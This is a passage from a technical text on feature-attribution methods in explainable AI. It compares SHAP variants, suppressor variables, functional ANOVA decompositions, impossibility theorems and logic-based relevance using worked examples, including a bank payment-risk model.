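So far, the disputed feature has been one that the model ignores. The opposite case is a feature that the model uses although it has no relation to the target, the quantity the model is trying to predict. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a target z that is either −1 or 1. The first feature measures it with some noise, and the second measures only the noise:

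x1 = z + noise, x2 = noise.

The model x1 − x2 recovers z perfectly. A model using only x2 could do no better than guessing, because the noise is unrelated to z. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it removes noise from another feature.

Suppose the noise is also −1 or 1 with equal probability. If z = 1 and the noise is −1, then x1 = 0, x2 = −1, and the output is 1. We can't tell from x1 = 0 alone whether z is 1 or −1.

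| Value function | Rule | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal average, or baseline (0,0) | any of the three | 0 | 1 |
| conditional average | first marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| conditional average | SHAP | ½ | ½ |
| conditional average | occlusion | 1 | 1 |

The marginal average gives all the credit to the feature that has no connection with the target, and none to the one that does.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a serious fault. They want attribution methods to have the statistical association property, meaning a feature gets a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Suppressors must therefore get a score of zero. The methods they list as failing include LIME, Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP, though they note that the result for Shapley values may depend on the value function.

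Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high attribution score for age may wrongly conclude that the model is faulty or that age is a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use attribution scores to check models, discover new relationships or choose treatments all assume that a high score indicates an association with the target.

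Following Janzing and colleagues' distinction between the program and the world, one can reply that the score describes the model, which does use x2. If the instrument that measures the noise broke and reported 1 instead of −1, the output in the example would flip from 1 to −1. An engineer who had seen a score of zero for x2 would not know to check that instrument. Haufe and colleagues answer that explaining only the model's function is not enough for the purposes they list.

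Both sides are right about their own question, but only one of the questions concerns a feature's effect on the prediction. Whether x2 is associated with z is a fact about the world and can't be determined from the formula x1 − x2. If the two features carried separate information about the target, the verdict on the same formula would be different. The statistical association property is therefore a sensible test for claims about diseases or customers, but it does not reliably test whether a score isolates what a feature does in the model.

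The association property also conflicts with the minimal axiom. Once we know x1, x2 determines z, so the minimal axiom requires x2 to have nonzero importance, while the association property requires zero. In the earlier example, where x2 was correlated with x1 but unused, the minimal axiom requires zero and the association property permits any value. People who say "irrelevant" features should get no credit therefore need to specify which kind of irrelevance they mean.

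One way to give suppressors zero attribution is to measure each feature's relationship to the target separately. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that this misses information that features carry only together. For example, if the target is 1 when two fair coins match and 0 otherwise, neither coin alone helps predict it. Their own method includes the other features but treats them as if someone had set their values by hand.

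They illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading. For a given high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because the breakfast explains the reading. Conditional SHAP therefore gives carbohydrates a negative score, as though a big breakfast protected against diabetes. If we imagine setting the glucose reading by hand, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, and the carbohydrate score becomes zero.

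In the noise example, if x2 causes the noise in x1, this method gives x2 zero and x1 ½. The scores no longer add up to the output of 1, so the method does not satisfy efficiency. It also requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be determined from data alone.

### Functional ANOVA with dependent inputs

The terms of a functional ANOVA are uncorrelated when the features are independent. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), this generally fails with realistic data. The conditional-average formula then doesn't separate the effects cleanly. For example, if f = x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.6, the formula gives x2 an effect of 0.6 and the pair an interaction of −0.6, although the model contains neither.

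*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older alternative that requires the term for a group of features to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group within it. An interaction term then contains nothing that its features could express separately. Under suitable conditions, only one decomposition meets this requirement. For f = x1, a single term for x1 meets it, so the terms for x2 and the interaction must be zero. The term for x1 keeps its full value of 1. Occlusion with the conditional average also gives x2 zero, but it reduces x1 to 0.4. Using the marginal average instead gives 1 and 0, but requires running the model on mismatched inputs, which this decomposition avoids.

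Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit set of building blocks for the terms when the features are continuous, so the decomposition can be computed by estimating coefficients. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) does the same for features with a limited number of categories, and uses the terms as dividends for Shapley scores.

In the bank example, one payment in ten comes from a new device, one in five is large, and half of the payments from new devices are large. The interaction term must average to zero over the payments from each type of device and over the payments of each size, which fixes it at 1.25 points for a large payment from a new device. The other terms can then be calculated.

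| Decomposition | New device | Large amount | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline (0,0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| marginal average | 2.25 | 0.95 | 2.25 |
| conditional average | 3.45 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| generalised functional ANOVA | 3 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Generalised ANOVA gives the device 3 points, none of which come from the model's x2 term. If the bank raised the coefficient of x2 from 1 to 4, the device would still get 3 points, but its effect under the conditional average would rise. In this respect, generalised ANOVA isolates the device's effect better than the conditional average.

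Of the device's 3 points, 1.2 come from the product term, because part of that product can be written as a function of the device alone. The size of that part depends on the data. If new devices and large amounts were equally common but independent of each other, the device would get 2.34 points instead of 3. The decomposition is unique for a given model and population, but the device's own effect still changes with its correlation with the amount.

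The method also has trouble with the cases where the dispute over averages is sharpest, which are duplicate columns and impossible combinations of values. Ferrere and colleagues assume that every combination of values within the features' ranges has some minimum density in the data, which excludes both. In the bank's case, the calculation divides by the frequency of each combination of device and amount, so it is undefined if any combination never occurs.

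## Whether meeting axioms makes an explanation useful

Even if everyone agreed on the baseline, and therefore on the new device's independent effect of 2 points, the analyst would still have to decide how to use that number. Weak isolation guarantees that the device's bar includes only effects that involve the device. This protection is useful, but people usually infer more from a bar. They take it to show what would happen if the feature changed, whether the model relies on something it should ignore, or which features to keep in the next version.

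The axiom doesn't settle any of these questions. If the same large payment had come from a familiar device, the output would have been 5 points lower, which is the device's occlusion score. SHAP's score of 3.5 and the independent effect of 2 both understate this difference. All three scores satisfy weak isolation, but only the independent effect, which is the furthest off, satisfies strict isolation.

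### Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied people who use scores to predict how a model responds when a feature moves a little from its actual value. They consider all methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline data. This is efficiency.
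- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Linearity in this sense is a mild isolation axiom. It says that a feature that doesn't interact with others should get the score it would have on its own. SHAP with the marginal average has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. For a model without interactions, the two properties leave only one possible score. If f_i is feature i's function, then

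score of i = f_i(x_i) − average of f_i(X_i),

which is the feature's independent effect.

The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously around its actual value and some of the baseline data to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Finally, for any response near the input, the class of possible models must contain one that responds that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

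A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the feature's actual value is 1, its baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 0.8 and 1.2. Each model in the table is linear between the listed points.

| Response near the input | Output at 0 | at 0.8 | at 1 | at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| falling | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
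| flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| rising, with a different output at the baseline | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A feature can score 2 whether the output rises, falls or stays the same. The two rising models behave identically near the input, but the feature's score is 2 in one and 0 in the other. The general proof fixes any chosen response inside the neighbourhood, then changes the slope of a straight piece outside it to produce any chosen score.

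Now suppose a user sees only the score and must decide whether the output rises or falls. The theorem measures success by two worst cases. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the user correctly answers "rises". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that the user correctly answers "falls". Some rising model and some falling model have the same score, so the user answers "falls" with the same probability p for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, so

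specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1. In the worst case, then, the scores are no better than guessing.

The models in this proof have no interactions, so occlusion, WeightedSHAP and the first marginal contribution give the same scores as SHAP when they use the same baseline, and the same argument applies to all of them. The scores fail because they compare the input with a baseline that may be far away, while the user is asking about changes nearby. Strictly isolating each feature's effect doesn't help, because other features' effects don't cause the failure.

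Bilodeau and colleagues also show that failures can occur in ordinary models. For the model ax² − x at x = 1, with background values that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6, the score is −0.6 when a is 1, even though the output rises as x increases. If we draw a from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs about 30% of the time.

In experiments from 2022, researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The first question matters to someone who wants a better result from the model, and the second to someone looking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost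 all the tests. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem concerns guarantees that cover a whole class of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads on any particular model. Knowing more about the model can make the scores informative. In a linear model, for example, a feature's score is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average, so dividing the score by that distance gives the model's response to the feature. The proof also covers only the marginal form of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional form but say that proving it would need a different technique.

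The theorem also doesn't affect questions that a score answers by definition. SHAP's 3.5 is still the device's share of the 6 points under Shapley's rule. A user who wants to know something else can often compute it directly. For the bank's yes-or-no features, running the model once with a familiar device gives the answer, which is 1 point.

For continuous features, the gradient describes how the prediction responds to small changes. In the table of four models, the gradients at the input are 5, −5, 0 and 5, which distinguish the three kinds of response. This works for any one differentiable model if the neighbourhood is small enough, but how small depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' formal statement is too strong on this point because it fixes the neighbourhood before the model is chosen. For any neighbourhood fixed in advance, a model can be flat at the input and start to rise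 inside that neighbourhood.

For larger changes, the user can run the model at many nearby values. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect any response of at least ε within a range of width δ. A response that reaches ε must be nonzero over a stretch at least ε/L wide. One run at a random point in the range therefore detects it with probability at least ε/(Lδ), and n runs all miss it with probability at most

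(1 − ε/(Lδ))^n.

If each run has a one in ten chance of detecting the response, 22 runs will detect it about 90% of the time. There are no false positives, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and extend it to groups of features, where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the size of the group. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability, if the pixels can change by 5% and L is 1. This takes a lot of computation, but it answers the user's question.

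### Building scores up from simple models

Some researchers think the axioms themselves are the problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine completeness, sensitivity and linearity. Sensitivity means that a feature that never changes the output scores zero. Their version of linearity is stronger than the one above, because the scores of any weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of the models' scores. They prove that any method that meets all three axioms gives a smooth model the scores

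gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder.

If small changes in a model's output can't cause large changes in the attribution scores, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how much the scores change when the output changes. All these methods therefore give nearly the same scores when a model is nearly linear. Critics of the product of gradient and input have found that it tends to act like an edge detector on images, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau suspect that methods satisfying the axioms share this fault.

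The bound is too loose to establish that for models with strong interactions. If the bank's inputs are continuous between 0 and 1, then d is 2, M is 3 and SHAP's L is 2. The bound then allows a remainder of up to 6 points, the entire output. It guarantees that the methods agree only when the model has little curvature, where there is little room for them to differ.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also warn that changing the axioms easily produces contradictions. For example, if the scores had to add up to the output itself, with no baseline, then the feature scores for a model that always outputs 5 would have to sum to 5, but sensitivity would require every score to be zero.

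They keep only linearity and build up scores from models simple enough for the right explanation to seem clear. With two features between 0 and 1, their main example works like this:

1. Start with a model that outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it.
2. If x1 falls within the rectangle's range for that feature, give x1 a score equal to the rectangle's length in the x2 direction. Otherwise give it zero. Score x2 in the same way. The idea is that if the rectangle covers nearly all values of x2, the condition on x1 does most of the work.
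3. Approximate the real model by many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there.
4. Add up the scores of the rectangles, and let the rectangles shrink.

In the limit, x1's score is the average output when x1 has its actual value and x2 varies evenly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this partial dependence. For the bank's model, it gives the device 4 points and the amount 3.5.

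These scores fail weak isolation. Half a point of the device's score of 4 comes from the amount's own term, and a feature that the model ignores would get the model's average output. Subtracting that average, 2.25, leaves 1.75 for the device and 1.25 for the amount, which are their independent effects when both inputs vary evenly. The framework allows this correction because its weights can be negative. In general, a feature's score is a weighted total of the model's outputs, so choosing an attribution method means choosing how to weight different parts of the input space.

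This yields exact formulas for decision trees and ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where it is linear. A feature's score is the sum of each region's weight times the network's output at the region's centre of mass. The published software instead approximates the scores by sampling or by using a grid.

It also lets researchers search for weights that do well on a chosen test. Taimeskhanov and Garreau do this for recall, the proportion of a linear model's used features that score above some threshold. But recall doesn't fall when unused features get credit. In the model 2x1 with an unused x2, giving both features the model's output at (1,1) scores each of them 2, and recall is perfect. Precision, which they treat separately, would be lower, and the sensitivity axiom that they gave up would rule out the score for x2.

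### Features that are logically irrelevant

João Marques-Silva and colleagues test SHAP against a logic-based definition of relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. For numerical outputs, "the same" can mean within a tolerance. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

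Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example with two binary features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1,1). The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, so x1 is sufficient and x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is ¾ when we know neither feature, 1 when we know x1, 1¼ when we know x2, and 1 when we know both. The scores are then:

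| Rule | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First marginal contribution | ¼ | ½ |
| SHAP | 0 | ¼ |
| Occlusion | −¼ | 0 |

SHAP gives zero to x1, which determines the output, and ¼ to x2, which makes no difference. Strict isolation still gives x2 more than x1. Occlusion agrees with the logic in this example, and with zero tolerance it always gives an irrelevant feature zero, because changing such a feature alone can't change the output. But it can also give zero to relevant features, such as both sensors in the alarm that needs only one.

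Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.5, but at that value an output of 1½ counts as the same as 1. Fixing x2 would then also be sufficient, so x2 would be relevant. Any smaller tolerance gives the result they describe.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) makes the outputs adjustable. If the outputs are 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1, the SHAP scores are 0 and α. The irrelevant feature gets the score α, which can be as large as we like. The paper also reports similar problems in Boolean classifiers and smooth regression models. The problem also occurs with fixed baselines. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x1 is 1 and 2x2 otherwise. For the input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, even though x2 has no effect on the output when x1 is 1.

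The scores can also change because of cases unlike the one being explained. In an example from *Explainability is Not a Game*, a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model always predicts one for honours students. Among non-honours students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban homes, seven for arts students from urban homes, and none for the rest. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, SHAP gives honours status a score of 0, the urban home 0.08 and science −0.5. If the predictions for non-honours arts students drop from four and seven to two and three, the score for honours status rises to 0.28, the largest in absolute value, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

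A defender of SHAP can say that relevance and SHAP scores measure different things. In the first example, x2 does affect the expected output when x1 is unknown, so the null player axiom doesn't require its score to be zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that such scores would mislead people however they are interpreted. It also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who say that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

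That statement is true only if "no influence" means that the feature never changes v, whichever other features are known. Most readers would assume it means that changing the feature couldn't change this prediction, and in that sense the statement is false. The examples therefore refute this common reading of the axiom, but not the axiom itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention an example of this misreading in practice, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival results. Their theorem is about continuous features, so it doesn't strictly cover this case, where a criterion is either applied or not. But x1 in the tree is also a yes-or-no feature, and its score is zero even though it determines the output.

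### Changing the value function instead of the axioms

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and blame the value function. One of several replacements they propose sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the tree, v is 1 for every set that contains x1, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. They prove that under this value function a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The scores also work for predictions that aren't numbers, such as types of disease.

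Suppose the bank's prediction is whether a payment goes to an analyst, which happens at 5 points or more. Only a large payment from a new device reaches that threshold, so neither feature is enough alone, and each scores ½. From these scores, the analyst can correctly conclude that the decision needed both features. Under strict isolation, both would score 0.

The new scores add up to 1 instead of 6, so they no longer show how many points each feature contributed. They can also be much harder to compute. For some kinds of Boolean circuit, ordinary SHAP has fast algorithms, but computing the new scores is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

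A replacement that needs less computation sets v(S) to the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. In the tree, this gives x1 a score of ½ and x2 a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues modified the SHAP software to use this definition and tested both versions on six small decision trees from earlier work. The original software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, while the modified version never did. These trees were known problem cases, so the result doesn't measure how often the original goes wrong in practice. The new definition also isn't guaranteed to prevent misleading scores, because it turns the model into a Boolean classifier, and SHAP can mislead on those too.

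The original scores and both replacements satisfy Shapley's axioms, each for its own value function. The improvement comes entirely from choosing a value function that matches the question.

### Selecting and ranking features

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) argues that Shapley's axioms can work against the goals of someone choosing which features to keep. For example, suppose two identical features each raise a model's accuracy by 10 points, but using both adds no more than using one. A third feature always adds 4 points. Efficiency and symmetry require the two copies to share their 10 points equally, so the Shapley scores are 5, 5 and 4. Someone who keeps the two highest-scoring features would keep both copies and gain 10 points, when one copy and the third feature would gain 14.

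Symmetry is a reasonable requirement for dividing credit between two copies of a feature, but a good selection should keep one copy and drop the other. Covert and colleagues describe a version of symmetry that suits selection better. If the best set contains one of two interchangeable features, swapping it for the other must give an equally good set. They find that feature selection methods satisfy this requirement and a version of the null player axiom, but don't seem to satisfy anything like efficiency or additivity.

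Scoring each feature in isolation doesn't solve the problem either. The first marginal contributions are 10, 10 and 4, which lead to the same poor choice. They also miss suppressor variables, which help only in combination with others. Occlusion gives 0, 0 and 4, so someone who could keep only one column would choose the third and gain 4 points instead of 10. The value of a feature depends on which others we keep, so a single score per feature can't represent it.

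Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that Shapley values are also less useful for feature selection and scientific discovery because they can give credit to irrelevant features. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why a feature's importance should depend on every submodel, and why importance should be additive when features interact.

For ranking, the tests of WeightedSHAP and TaylorPODA described earlier give little support to stricter axioms.

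### What axioms are good for

We have no list of correct scores for a loan decision to compare a method against, so axioms are one of the few ways to catch a bad method. Checking them quickly reveals whether a method credits features the model ignores, or includes one feature's independent effect in another's score. It can also reveal software mistakes, such as when a program meant to compute exact SHAP scores produces scores that don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

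Sarpong and Commey add that axioms help explain why methods disagree. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which different explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Comparing the axioms each method satisfies can turn a usually unproductive dispute about which method is correct into a choice about what the scores should mean. If the methods satisfy the same axioms, their results may differ because of the baseline or the value function. Axioms can also show that two methods that look different compute the same thing, as exact Shapley values and a certain weighted regression do.

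Axioms can also reveal conflicts between reasonable requirements. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) studies a measure that scores a feature by its largest marginal contribution. Under this measure, a feature's importance across all cases can differ from the average of its importance in each case, although it seems natural for the two to match. Suppose a feature adds 4 points alone and nothing after another feature on one payment, but nothing alone and 4 points after the other feature on a second payment. Its largest contribution is 4 on both payments, so its average importance is 4. If we average the contributions first, it adds 2 points in either position, so its overall importance is 2.

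Harel and colleagues also show that SHAP scores can't always be true to both the model and the data, even when the model predicts perfectly. If a dataset lists height in both centimetres and inches, a model that uses one column and a model that uses both equally can make identical predictions but get different scores. Better computation would not remove either conflict, so someone has to choose which requirement to give up.

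An axiom can therefore justify rejecting a method, or at least explain what the method measures, but it can't establish that people who see the scores will make better decisions. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is an open problem which axioms people want explanations to satisfy and whether satisfying them makes explanations more useful.

### What a user should be told

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things a study should report alongside its scores. The table applies the checklist to the bank's SHAP chart.

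| Item | Entry for the bank's chart |
|---|---|
| Model and output | 2x1 + x2 + 3x1x2, in points of risk, for one payment |
| Features and display | two yes-or-no features, with signed scores that add up to 6 |
| Reference | an ordinary payment from a familiar device, which scores 0 |
| Value function | absent features take their reference values |
| Sets or path | both orders of adding the two features |
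| Axioms | meets efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity; meets weak but not strict isolation |
| Approximation | none |
| Sanity check | whether the scores change when the model's coefficients are replaced with random ones |
| Faithfulness and stability | an AUP of 4, the lowest possible, and how much the scores move when the input changes slightly |
| Known failure modes | the scores depend on the reference and don't show the effect of changing one feature |

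According to Sarpong and Commey, published studies have wrongly claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution score.

Most of the checklist is for researchers who want to reproduce or compare results, and an analyst with a queue of payments won't read ten entries for each one. The checklist also has no separate item for how much of the prediction comes from interactions, which the analyst needs to interpret the device's 3.5 points. The bank could put the essentials in a short note under the chart: "This chart compares the payment with an ordinary one from a familiar device. Three of the six points arise only because the device is new and the amount is large, and the chart splits them equally between device and amount. The payment would have scored 1 if it had come from a familiar device."
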